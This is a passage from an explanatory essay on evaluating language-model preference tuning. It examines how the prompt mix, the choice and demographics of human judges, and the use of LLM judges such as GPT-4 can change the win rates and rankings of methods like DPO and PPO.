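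The ranking of methods also depended on model size. SimPO, a variant of DPO, ranked last of the five at 1.5 billion parameters but had the highest score of any method Li tested at 7 billion. A result from one task and one model size therefore may not hold for other tasks or other sizes.

### The prompt mix is a hidden weighting

Benchmarks that cover several tasks usually report one overall win rate, which depends on the share of prompts from each task. Suppose a method wins 60% of comparisons on summaries and 45% on code. If 80% of the prompts ask for summaries and the rest ask for code, its overall win rate is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 45, or 57%. If only 20% ask for summaries, it is 48%. The method wins more than half of all comparisons whenever more than a third of the prompts ask for summaries.

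In results from Spangher and colleagues, IPO had a higher win rate than PPO against the SFT model on summaries (69% to 58%) but a lower one in dialogue (51% to 59%). IPO therefore has the higher average if more than about 42% of the prompts are for summaries, and PPO has it otherwise, so whoever chooses the mix of prompts can unintentionally determine which method wins.

For the InstructGPT project, OpenAI compared its RLHF model with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. On prompts from customers, human judges preferred the RLHF model's answers 78% of the time against the FLAN model and 79% against the T0 model.

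Customers often wanted open-ended writing, while the public collections lean towards tasks with short, checkable answers, such as classification. The RLHF model had also trained on customers' prompts, which gave it an advantage on their requests. The comparison is good evidence that success on a broad collection of public tasks does not guarantee success on what customers ask for. It is weak evidence for RLHF as a method, because the models differed in their training prompts as well as their training method.

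*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same answers to the same questions can support very different model rankings, depending on how the questions are weighted. The study used over 21,000 questions from five public benchmarks and a ranking of models by helpfulness. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the unweighted average score had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the helpfulness ranking. Weights learned from smaller models raised the correlation to 0.71. The helpfulness ranking came from a reward model rather than from people, and with a different reward model the correlation rose only to 0.33.

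Fleisig and colleagues suggested giving each kind of prompt on Arena equal weight. This prevents the result from depending mostly on whichever kind is most common, but equal weights suit only users who want each kind of help equally often. Publishing a win rate and number of votes for each task lets a hospital and a software company apply their own weights.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

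Reddit summaries and news summaries are closely related tasks, so transfer between them is a fairly easy test. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had models trained on Reddit posts summarise news without further training. Judges rated the summaries from 1 to 7 instead of comparing pairs, because these models' summaries were about half as long as those from models trained on news. The RLHF models did much better than SFT models trained on the same Reddit data. The largest RLHF model nearly matched a model of the same size fine-tuned on news.

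The reward model also transferred to news summaries. When it chose between two summaries, its choice matched a judge's 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as two judges agreed with each other (66.9%). This suggests that it had learned something about summaries in general, not only those of Reddit posts. However, the human-written news summaries in this dataset are a low standard, since judges preferred the first three sentences of the article to them.

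DPO also kept its lead over PPO when Rafailov and colleagues tested both methods on news articles instead of Reddit posts. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, DPO's 36% win rate and PPO's 26% against human-written news summaries imply that DPO would win about 62% of direct comparisons, up from 54% on Reddit. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and both tasks are summarisation.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated the Reddit-to-news test with newer models and more methods. Besides SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO, they tested KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad, and ORPO, which combines imitation and preference learning in one stage. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to compare each summary with a human-written one. These are the results for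 Llama trained only on Reddit data.

| Method | Win rate against human-written summaries, Reddit | Win rate against human-written summaries, news |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90% | 58% |
| KTO | 81% | 51% |
| GRPO | 63% | 59% |
| ORPO | 61% | 35% |
| SFT | 60% | 36% |
| PPO | 44% | 60% |

The methods ranked differently on Reddit and news. DPO led PPO by 46 points on Reddit, while PPO led by less than two points on news, which is best read as a tie. The rank correlation between the two sets of results is about −0.1.

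Much of this comes from PPO's odd result on Reddit, where PPO training lowered the win rate from 60% for the starting SFT model to 44%. Karouzos and colleagues partly attribute the drop to PPO's known instability, and much of DPO's huge lead may be due to the PPO model being badly trained. Without PPO, the rank correlation is 0.6, though five methods are too few for a firm estimate.

The large drops for DPO, KTO and ORPO fit the explanation Karouzos and colleagues favour, which is that these methods learn from a fixed set of Reddit preferences, so each pass through the data reinforces whatever distinguished good Reddit summaries. GRPO, which generates new answers during training, lost only four points on news. But when OLMo was trained with DPO on Reddit data alone, its scores on Reddit and news differed by only about one point, so DPO does not always cause a large drop.

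### Cooking questions, harmful requests and loss of variety

Karouzos and colleagues also tested two other shifts. In one, they trained models on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on questions from a cooking forum. Most win rates changed by less than eight points, but part of this apparent transfer came from the judge ignoring style. For example, a DPO model trained on the engineers' forum was asked why people put vegetables under a roasting turkey, and it explained how the vegetables soak up fat and prevent smoke and fires. When the researchers told the judge to penalise answers unsuited to a cooking forum, the win rates of models trained only on engineering answers fell by three to four points.

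In the safety test, models learned from pairs of answers to prompts about cybercrime, and an automatic filter then checked their answers to prompts about violence and physical harm. On OLMo, without a prior SFT stage, 76% of KTO's answers passed, compared with 58% of DPO's. A developer could not have predicted this from DPO's 90% on Reddit summaries.

The training data often mattered more than the method. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, answer prompts from the new domain, and treated its answers as better than the original human ones. After training on these pairs, Llama-3.1-8B's win rates on news rose to between 78% and 84% with SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO and GRPO, and the spread between the five methods shrank from 24 points to 5. The larger model's skill explains only part of the gain. When the larger model wrote Reddit summaries instead of news summaries, DPO's win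 rate on news was 63% rather than 79%.

Training on the larger model's answers made the summaries less varied. The researchers sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and measured how much the summaries of one text differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means they were all alike. The SFT model trained on Reddit scored 0.46 and the DPO model 0.24. After training on the larger model's answers, SFT, DPO, KTO and ORPO all scored 0.07 or 0.08, while PPO and GRPO scored higher, at 0.22 and 0.25. About 10% of the summaries from a model trained on those answers followed the same template, beginning "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of human-written ones.

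A win rate can't show whether a model's summaries are too similar to each other, because the judge sees only one of them at a time. The similarity matters little to someone who reads a single summary, but it would make a news site that publishes thousands sound monotonous.

The study tested each shift in only one direction, and it checked GPT-5-nano against people only on the question-answering task, with 60 items per forum. The evidence that rankings can change is strong enough to take seriously, but the size of each change may depend on the particular training runs.

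### Ranking by quality as well as task

A method can also be better on one quality and worse on another, and different qualities matter for different tasks. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained one 7-billion-parameter SFT model with each of PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on the same mix of general instructions and safety examples. A larger language model judged most of the results. No method was best on all five qualities they measured: factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity and proactivity (offering useful alternatives when refusing a harmful request).

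The study used TL;DR as an unfamiliar task, because under 1% of the general instructions asked for summaries. On ordinary instructions, DPO and KTO tended to write longer answers than the SFT model, while PPO tended to write more concise ones. On TL;DR, DPO and KTO did exceptionally well on conciseness. Relative to PPO's, DPO's conciseness score was 15 to 19 points better on TL;DR than on ordinary instructions. Testing only summaries would have given a misleading picture of how long DPO's answers to ordinary instructions were.

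Safety results varied even more. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests at a temperature of 0.1. The first set of prompts resembles the training data, while BeaverTails and DataAdvisor are separate collections.

| Method | Prompts like the training data | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
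| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

On familiar prompts, KTO looks slightly safer than PPO. On DataAdvisor, KTO complied with more than a third of the harmful requests, while PPO complied with almost none. The judge's safety verdicts matched human ones 98% of the time, so judging errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large. All three columns cover the same broad task, refusing harmful requests, which suggests that even safety alone needs to be tested on several sets of prompts.

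### The case for a narrow test

Researchers have good reasons to start with one small task. They can give two methods the same data and starting model, and they might learn more from a narrow, careful comparison than from a broad, badly controlled one. Judges also need little time or expertise. If a summary takes a minute to judge and a researched answer takes twenty, 272 judgements take about 4.5 hours for summaries and 91 hours for research. A study that retrains for each task also needs much more compute. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days to fine-tune their 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on one task.

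This defence works for claims that don't generalise over tasks. One task is enough to show that a method can work, or to refute the claim that another method always wins. When Rafailov and colleagues write that DPO can align models with human preferences as well as existing methods do, a good result on summaries supports the claim, because it is only about what DPO can do. A narrow test is also a reasonable first filter, since the methods that did worst on summaries in Spangher and colleagues' study did badly in dialogue too. Some advantages, such as DPO not needing a separate reward model, don't depend on the task.

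The defence fails when people use the same result to recommend a default method for general assistants. Developers usually train an assistant on many kinds of prompts at once, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the ranking of the leading methods often changes from task to task. Narrow training can also cause harmful behaviour on unrelated tasks, which a test on the original task would not detect.

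A broader study need not cost much more. Janiak and colleagues trained one model per method on mixed data and tested it on several sets of prompts, so adding tasks required no more training. A human study could do the same with four or five tasks chosen to differ as much as possible, such as a summary, a long conversation, a factual question, a piece of code and a request the model should refuse. With σ at 8 points, five tasks and 272 votes would give a margin of about 9 points for the average. That margin would be too wide to confirm a lead as small as DPO's, but the study would show whether the lead reverses sharply on any of the tasks.

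## How the choice of judges changes the result

Researchers at OpenAI hired people to judge summaries of Reddit posts in 2019 and again in 2020, and the two groups took opposite views of copying text from the posts. The fifth premise of the argument from votes to alignment is that a difference found with one group of judges holds for others. Generalizing from DPO's 58% win rate against PPO depends heavily on this premise, because the votes came from about eleven people at Stanford.

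### Two verdicts on copying

In the 2019 study, Ziegler and colleagues tested a crude baseline that copied the first three sentences of each post. Three judges compared the copy with the Reddit user's own summary, and a majority preferred the copy for 97% of 1,024 posts. The copies also beat the main fine-tuned model, by 55% to 45%.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the judges weren't evaluating the quality the researchers had wanted the model to learn. In a separate check, authors and judges each picked the best of four summaries of the same post. An author and a judge agreed 38% of the time, according to a table in the appendix. (The main text gives 46%, which the table lists as the rate between two judges.) Two authors agreed 61% of the time, and random guessing would give 25%.

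Stiennon and colleagues supervised their judges much more closely in 2020. New judges went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They also answered judges' questions in a shared chat room and fired the weakest performers. On the most thoroughly checked set of pairs, judges agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. In the main evaluation, judges and researchers agreed on 73% of pairs. Copying now did poorly on Reddit posts, although this result comes from scores between 1 and 7 rather than votes.

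The raw agreement rates aren't comparable, because guessing succeeds half the time with two summaries and a quarter of the time with four. The next table corrects for guessing as kappa does.

| Who is compared | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| A judge and a researcher | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The researchers agreed with each other about as much in both years, but the judges' agreement with them tripled. The less favourable figures, 46% for 2019 and 73% for 2020, rescale to 0.28 and 0.46, a smaller but still clear increase.

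Training and selection probably explain much of this, but the two studies also differed in other ways:

- In 2020, the researchers kept only posts from forums that general readers could understand, and removed very short human-written summaries, which were usually poor. Copying therefore faced stronger competition.
- The 2019 instructions told judges to penalise information missing from the post and didn't mention copying. The 2020 instructions also covered clarity, purpose, conciseness and style, and judges wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they read the post.
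- In 2019, judges' choices fed into training almost immediately, so Scale AI had to work fast and often spotted bad work too late. In 2020, the researchers sent out large batches and had time to check them.
- The 2020 models were larger, and the judges came from Upwork, a freelancing site, and another labelling company as well as from Scale AI.

Better-trained judges didn't always reject copying either. For news articles, the 2020 judges rated the first three sentences 6.23 out of 7 on average and the human-written summaries 5.54. Stiennon and colleagues examined 143 of these judgements, including 20 in which the copied sentences had won by at least three points. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, often because its writer assumed readers had seen the headline. In 10 of the 20, it included information that wasn't in the article. The researchers decided the judges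 had been reasonable. The 2019 judges may likewise have had good reasons for disliking some of the summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts.

### What training does to the word "humans"

Stiennon and colleagues openly used their own standard, defining the task as writing the best possible summaries "according to our judgments". They hired judges to apply that standard because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves, much as exam boards train markers.

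When judges are trained to apply OpenAI's criteria, a win means that those judges prefer the model's summaries. It is weaker evidence about what people without that training prefer. The judges' high agreement with researchers doesn't strengthen this evidence, because the project selected judges partly for agreeing. If some readers care most about a summary's humour and the researchers don't, screening will tend to remove those readers and leave their preferences out of the benchmark.

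Screening can also reinforce a standard that the researchers don't share. In 2019, Scale AI tested its freelancers on questions where several of its trusted judges had agreed, and dropped those who did badly. If the trusted judges liked copying, the screening would have kept others who liked it too. On Reddit summaries, the judges agreed with each other more often than with the researchers (46% against 38%), as one would expect if they shared a standard of their own. The difference is small relative to its margin of error, so this is weak evidence.

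Researchers aren't ideal judges of their own models. Ziegler and colleagues routinely judged results themselves because they knew they would do the task honestly, but they felt uneasy about publishing the numbers and mostly didn't. Stiennon and colleagues thought their approach suited summaries, where people largely agree about what is good. For tasks where people disagree about the right behaviour, they recommended hiring judges from the groups the model will affect.

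### Skill, taste and values

Judges can disagree because one of them is better at the task. Suppose a doctor and a student compare two explanations of a drug's side effects, and only the doctor notices that one names the wrong drug. The student would probably change their vote if told about the error, so a benchmark should give the doctor's vote more weight.

Two judges who notice the same things in a summary can still disagree because their tastes differ. One may like a joke that the other finds annoying. Neither is mistaken, and the right judges are the people who will read the summaries. A company could also give each reader the style they like.

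Differences in values are harder to settle, because people care about the answers that others receive. If one judge wants a model to explain how to pick a lock and another wants it to refuse, giving each judge their preferred model won't satisfy the second, who doesn't want burglars to have the explanation. A more representative sample of judges can show how many people are on each side, but it can't settle the dispute.

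Votes alone don't show why judges disagree. Researchers can learn something about the cause by showing judges each other's reasons and asking them to vote again. Disagreements that disappear probably came from differences in the judges' skill, though some judges may change their votes only to go along with the others.

### Judges who supplied no training data

A model trained on one group's choices might please only that group. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this for InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test that measured, among other things, how well candidates recognised harmful or sensitive text. They also hired people from the same companies who did not take the screening test and had produced none of the training data. These new judges also greatly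 preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, at about the same rate as the original judges.

They also divided the original judges into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the judges they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the models' advantage over guessing was about an eighth smaller for new judges.

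This is good evidence that InstructGPT hadn't merely learned the quirks of particular contractors. It is much weaker evidence about people in general, because both sets of judges came from the same companies. Ouyang and colleagues say their training judges were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The comparison was also easy to judge. The original judges preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and almost any group would probably have agreed that a model trained to follow instructions was better at it. Another group could much more easily disagree with DPO's 58% win rate over PPO.

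The judges in Ouyang and colleagues' study hadn't written the prompts. When a customer asked for a slogan, a contractor had to guess what the customer wanted, and could prefer an answer the customer would have rejected. The judges' instructions also changed during the study. Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore give a different verdict because the instructions had changed.

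Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write that they aligned their models to the preferences of a specific group, which includes themselves because they wrote the instructions. OpenAI's customers also influenced the result by supplying prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI picked these customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards the employees' networks.

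### Expert readers and general readers

The case for expert judges is strong on technical subjects. Someone who doesn't know a field can tell whether a literature review reads well, but usually not whether it discusses the right papers. SciArena, a voting site launched in 2025, uses Arena's format for questions about scientific literature and collects votes from researchers. However, votes from researchers alone can't show how often general readers would have chosen differently.

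Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) collected votes from both kinds of reader for *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked 28 writers from leading US graduate programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 celebrated authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and sample passages. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

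The same 28 writers then compared AI excerpts with human ones without knowing which was which, though they never judged their own. The researchers also recruited 516 general readers with college degrees to make blind comparisons, using Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for online studies. The published results are odds ratios, which look more extreme than the underlying votes because each is the square of the odds that a reader picked the AI excerpt. The table converts them into win rates against the human writers.

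| Question | Readers | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | Expert | 27% | 58% |
| Which is better written? | General | 57% | 70% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Expert | 29% | 74% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | General | 51% | 80% |

Experts clearly preferred the human writers to the prompted models, while general readers preferred the prompted models. But both groups gave the fine-tuned models a higher win rate than the prompted ones, so they agreed that fine-tuning helped.

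Experts and general readers disagreed about how much fine-tuning helped. No reader compared a prompted excerpt with a fine-tuned one, but applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the quality results gives a rough prediction that fine-tuned excerpts would win about 79% of the time among experts and 63% among general readers. The prediction is rough partly because the prompted results cover three models and 50 authors, while the fine-tuned results cover only GPT-4o and 30 authors. The fine-tuning was a form of supervised fine-tuning on books, so the study doesn't show whether the two groups would agree about DPO and PPO.

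The results don't show whether the groups differed in skill or in taste. Among the prompted excerpts, experts tended to reject those that an AI-detection program rated as most obviously machine-written, and clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. General readers didn't penalise such excerpts. The program flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, which is consistent with the experts' change in preference. Perhaps general readers noticed the clichés and didn't mind them, or perhaps they overlooked them and would have changed their votes if someone had pointed them out, but nobody asked them to vote again.

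General readers also agreed with each other on the quality of prompted excerpts only slightly more often than chance would predict. Their kappa was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts. Either their tastes differed or many of their votes were unstable.

Which group to believe depends on the claim. Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to know whether AI writing could take sales from human authors. General readers are the better judges of that because they buy more of the books. A literary magazine choosing what to publish has more reason to trust the experts. However, the experts had written the competing human excerpts, so they may have recognised and favoured habits from their own training.

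Collecting many votes doesn't remove the need to choose suitable judges. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones. The random error in that figure is well under one percentage point, but the figure only describes people who chose to take the quiz.

### Age, ethnicity and politics in HUMAINE

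In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) built the HUMAINE benchmark to measure how much model rankings vary between parts of the population. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and United Kingdom through Prolific and compared 28 models. They aimed to collect similar numbers of comparisons from 22 groups. Six groups combined a country with an age band, eight were ethnic groups within a country, and eight were groups of party supporters or independents. One person could belong to several groups.

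Each judge picked a topic and talked with two anonymous models side by side, sending every message to both. After at least three turns, the judge said which model was better overall and on four narrower qualities, with ties allowed.

Petrova and colleagues analysed the votes with a statistical model that gives each language model a base score and adjusts it for the judge's age, ethnicity and politics. It estimates the scores and adjustments together, so it can attribute a young Democrat's choices partly to age and partly to politics. They then weighted the adjustments by each group's share of the population in census data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 language models.

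Judges' age made the most difference to the rankings. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but among people aged 55 and over it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older judges. Older judges also declared ties slightly more often, at 12.5% against 9.7% for the youngest.

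Noise may account for part of the average shift of 2.8 places, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, and a small change in votes can move such models several places. The comparison with ethnicity and politics is stronger evidence that age matters. Random error affects those rankings too, and the groups were of similar size, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why age moved models about twice as far.

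The difference between age groups may come partly from the topics people chose rather than from age itself. Judges picked their own topics, so older people may have asked about different things, and some models may be better at those things. Asking people of all ages to judge the same set of conversations would separate the two explanations.

The small effect of politics also needs careful interpretation, because most conversations were requests for information, and health, sport, technology and cooking were among the most common subjects. Democrats and Republicans have little reason to disagree about a recipe, but might disagree much more about answers on abortion. Judges called a tie 65% of the time on the question about trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Ordinary chats seem to give people little basis for judging safety, so HUMAINE is better evidence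 about taste than about values.

Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which sells access to the kind of carefully recruited sample they recommend. They released the data, so others can check the analysis. HUMAINE compares finished products, and age groups might disagree less about two fine-tuning methods applied to the same starting model.

Still, the age result is a problem for research on the TL;DR task, where judges have mostly been young. Of the 21 judges who answered Stiennon and colleagues' survey, two were in their fifties and none was older. The Stanford volunteers who compared DPO with PPO were mostly students.

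### No demographic effect on tone in PRISM

PRISM, the dataset of scored conversations, covers more countries. Its 1,500 participants come from 75 countries, an average of 20 people per country, which is too few for most national comparisons. *HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) uses PRISM and four other datasets to study whether people like models to sound human. It measures human-like tone with the language model GPT-2, which estimates whether a text is more likely to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said". A friendly greeting scores high, and computer code scores low.

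People generally preferred less human-like answers, and the preferred answers in PRISM were about 4% less human-like. Cheng and colleagues found no statistically significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

This result is compatible with HUMAINE's because Cheng and colleagues tested one feature of the answers, while HUMAINE recorded which model people chose for any reason. Young and old judges might feel the same about a chatty tone and still differ over length, detail or layout. The lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that the groups were the same. With an overall preference of 4%, differences between groups are likely to be smaller still, and 1,500 people may be too few to detect them.

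The topic did matter. For greetings, the answers PRISM participants preferred were about 3% *more* human-like than the ones they rejected. This somewhat supports the idea that topics account for part of HUMAINE's age effect.

### How a different mix of judges changes the winner

Suppose one group of judges chooses model A over model B 60% of the time, and a second group chooses A 30% of the time. If 60% of a study's judges come from the first group, A's win rate is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 30, or 48%, so B wins. If 80% come from the first group, A's win rate is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30, or 54%, so A wins. The models' answers and each group's preferences are the same in both cases. A wins whenever more than two thirds of the judges belong to the first group.

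Screening judges can have the same effect. If the researchers belong to the first group and keep only judges who agree with them, A's win rate could rise to 60%. Agreement between judges would also rise, so the study would look more reliable even though its judges had become less representative.

Suppose that 20% of the people who read such summaries resemble the Stanford volunteers and choose DPO over PPO 58% of the time. DPO would lose its overall lead if everyone else chose it 48% of the time or less, a difference of at least ten points between computer scientists and other readers. In the literary study, experts and general readers differed by 30 points on the quality of prompted models' writing and by 12 points on that of fine-tuned models. Taste matters less in judging Reddit summaries than in judging literary prose, so the difference would probably be smaller for summaries, but nobody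 has measured it.

### Reweighting and separate results

When researchers know how their judges differ from the population, they can reweight the votes, as Petrova and colleagues did with census data. In the two-group example, a study with the 80/20 mix would find win rates of 60% in the first group and 30% in the second. Weighting these rates by the groups' true population shares, 60% and 40%, gives the correct overall win rate of 48%.

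Reweighting is less precise when one group cast few votes. If only 14 of 272 votes came from the second group, those 14 would count for 40% of the result, and the margin of error would grow from about 6 points to 10. Reweighting cannot estimate the preferences of a group that cast no votes, so no weighting of the Stanford votes can show what retired teachers think of DPO's summaries.

Weighting votes also corrects only for traits that the researchers recorded. A 70-year-old who does paid studies on Prolific is probably more comfortable with computers than most people that age, and giving this person's vote more weight doesn't change that.

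Evaluators must also choose which population the judges' votes should represent, and different defensible choices can produce different winners from the same votes. Census weights suit a public service that everyone uses. A company might prefer to weight by its customers, who may be younger than the country as a whole. For text that mainly affects a minority group, Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to judges from that group.

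Publishing separate results for each group lets readers choose which judges to rely on and shows disagreements that an average hides, but it requires more votes. Detecting a ten-point difference in win rate between two groups of equal size, with a 90% chance of success, takes about 1,050 independent votes in total. That is four times as many as it takes to distinguish a 60% win rate from a tie. Testing 22 groups at the usual 5% significance level would also produce about one false alarm on average if all the groups had the same preferences.

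Ouyang and colleagues also suggest training models that different groups can adapt to their own preferences. This would work well for differences in taste but wouldn't resolve the dispute over lock-picking. They note that a model adapted to one group's values might still affect everyone else.

### Maximal lotteries and distortion

A developer who must serve everyone with one system needs a rule for combining conflicting votes. Bradley-Terry scores assume that all judges share one underlying ranking, apart from random error, and they amount to a Borda count when judges differ. Voting theorists have studied an alternative called a maximal lottery since the 1960s. It assigns each model a probability so that a model drawn at random with those probabilities would win at least half the votes, on average, against any rival.

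In the earlier cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by two to one, the maximal lottery gives each model a probability of one third. Any model compared with one drawn from this lottery has an average win rate of 50%, because it is equally likely to face itself (50%), the model it beats (67%) or the model that beats it (33%). If one model beats every other head to head, the lottery always picks it. Adding a weak third model therefore can't take first place from a model that beats both of the others, although it can under a Borda count.

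A maximal lottery doesn't protect minorities. If the vote between two models is 52% to 48%, it picks the majority's choice every time. It is also awkward for comparing fine-tuning methods, because it gives how often to use each model instead of a full ranking.

Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang proved in 2025 that training a model as if all users shared one preference can also lower users' average satisfaction. They measured each method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio between the highest average satisfaction any model could give users and the average that the method's model gives them, so 1 would be perfect. When users choose decisively, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about twice the lowest that any method can achieve from comparisons, and it can be far larger depending on which pairs of answers the judges see. A method based on the same idea as maximal lotteries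 achieves the lowest value.

Votes can mislead in this way because they are poor at recording strong preferences. Suppose 60% of users choose A 90% of the time, and 40% choose B 99% of the time. A wins with 54% of the votes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, however, the first group rates A 2.2 points above B and the second rates B 4.6 points above A, so B is ahead by half a point when averaged over all users. The second group's preference is about twice as strong on this scale, but choosing B 99% of the time instead of 90% adds only nine votes in a hundred.

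These results describe the worst case, so they don't show that RLHF or DPO serves real users badly. They also depend on the assumption that decisive choices reflect strong preferences, but people can choose almost unanimously and hardly care, as when one answer has a single spelling mistake. Stiennon and colleagues had judges rate their confidence in each comparison on a nine-point scale, which comes slightly closer to measuring strength, but a judge can be certain about a difference that hardly matters. Asking judges how much they would mind getting the other answer would be more direct.

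## Language models used in place of human judges

Recruiting suitable human judges is slow and expensive, so many researchers ask a language model to pick the better answer instead. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, point out that developers often claim their fine-tuning methods better match human preferences even though only an LLM judge has compared the answers. A win rate from an LLM judge is a prediction of how people would vote. Using it as evidence of people's preferences assumes that the judge's mistakes don't favour one of the methods.

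### How an LLM judge works

Most LLM judges are ordinary chat models with written instructions. In the DPO study, GPT-4 received a question, a Reddit post and two summaries of it in random order. It had to write one sentence comparing the summaries, then answer "A" or "B" on a new line.

Arena-Hard-Auto is a popular automatic benchmark with 500 questions. The judge first writes its own answer to each question. It then reasons step by step and compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed opponent, an early version of GPT-4, on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, which gives 1,000 judgements per model. A Bradley-Terry model converts these into a win rate.

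Feuer and colleagues varied the parts of this procedure and found that the choice of opponent and the judge's instructions affected the scores most. Replacing the carefully selected questions with posts from non-technical forums such as AskHistorians hardly changed the models' ranking. This suggests the judge responded mostly to features that a model's answers share across subjects.

Researchers validate an LLM judge by giving it pairs of answers that people have already voted on. They can check how often it agrees with individual votes, or whether it gives each method the same win rate as people do. A judge can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

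### How GPT-4 reversed the result between DPO and PPO

Rafailov and colleagues tried two prompts. In the simple one, they asked GPT-4 which summary better covered the most important points, almost exactly what the Stanford volunteers were asked in the survey. With this prompt, GPT-4 favored long, repetitive summaries more than people did. The researchers therefore wrote a second prompt, adding that a good summary is "both precise and concise" and that GPT-4 should mark down irrelevant details.

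| Summaries compared with PPO at temperature 0 | Win rate, people | Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| SFT | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| PPO at temperature 1 | 17% | 13% | 12% |

PPO beat DPO when the language model judged with the simple prompt, but the result reversed with the concise prompt. Yet in this comparison, the model's choices matched individual human votes slightly more often with the simple prompt (70%) than with the concise one (67%).

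The direction of the disagreements explains this. People chose DPO in about 158 of 272 votes, and a 47% win rate would be about 128. To reach 128 while disagreeing on 30% of the votes, GPT-4 must have chosen PPO in about 56 cases where people chose DPO, and DPO in only 26 where people chose PPO. With the concise prompt, it disagreed more often, but the two kinds of disagreement were more even, at about 50 and 39. Because disagreements in opposite directions cancel in the total, the concise prompt gave a win rate closer to the human one.

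GPT-4 judged only 150 different pairs of summaries, so each of its two win rates has a margin of error of about eight points, and neither rules out a tie. The three-point difference in agreement could also be due to chance. Still, a researcher with no human votes could not have known which of the two winners to report.

A judge can agree with people as often as any judge could and still give a badly wrong win rate. Suppose that on every prompt, 60% of people prefer model A's answer. A judge that always picks A agrees with 60% of votes, the highest rate possible, but gives A a win rate of 100% instead of 60%.

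Rafailov and colleagues call GPT-4 a reasonable proxy for human judges because it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. That standard is easy to meet when people often disagree. If each volunteer picked the more popular summary of a pair with probability q, two volunteers would agree q² + (1 − q)² of the time. The volunteers agreed 65% of the time, which implies that q is about 77%. A judge that always identified the more popular summary would therefore match about 77% of single votes, well above GPT-4's 67% to 70%.

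### What the human votes justify

Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main summarisation results because it generally gave win rates closer to those from human judges. Its win rate differed from the human one by 4 points for DPO and 11 for SFT, compared with 11 and 16 for the other prompt. It did slightly worse on PPO at temperature 1. This is a sensible way to choose a prompt, and it supports using the concise prompt to compare similar models on Reddit summaries.

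GPT-4's 54% win rate for DPO isn't a second, independent piece of evidence that DPO beats PPO, because the researchers chose the prompt partly for coming closer to the volunteers' 58%. If the volunteers had preferred PPO, this matchup would have counted in favour of the simple prompt. Testing the chosen prompt properly would require new human votes. However, both prompts gave lower win rates than people did in all three matchups, so GPT-4 seems to have favoured PPO at temperature 0 more than people did and, if anything, probably understated DPO's lead.

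The human study also covered only Reddit summaries, so Rafailov and colleagues didn't check GPT-4 against human votes on news articles or dialogue. For news articles, they kept the concise prompt and replaced "forum post" with "news article". For dialogue, they used a third prompt that asked which response was more helpful.

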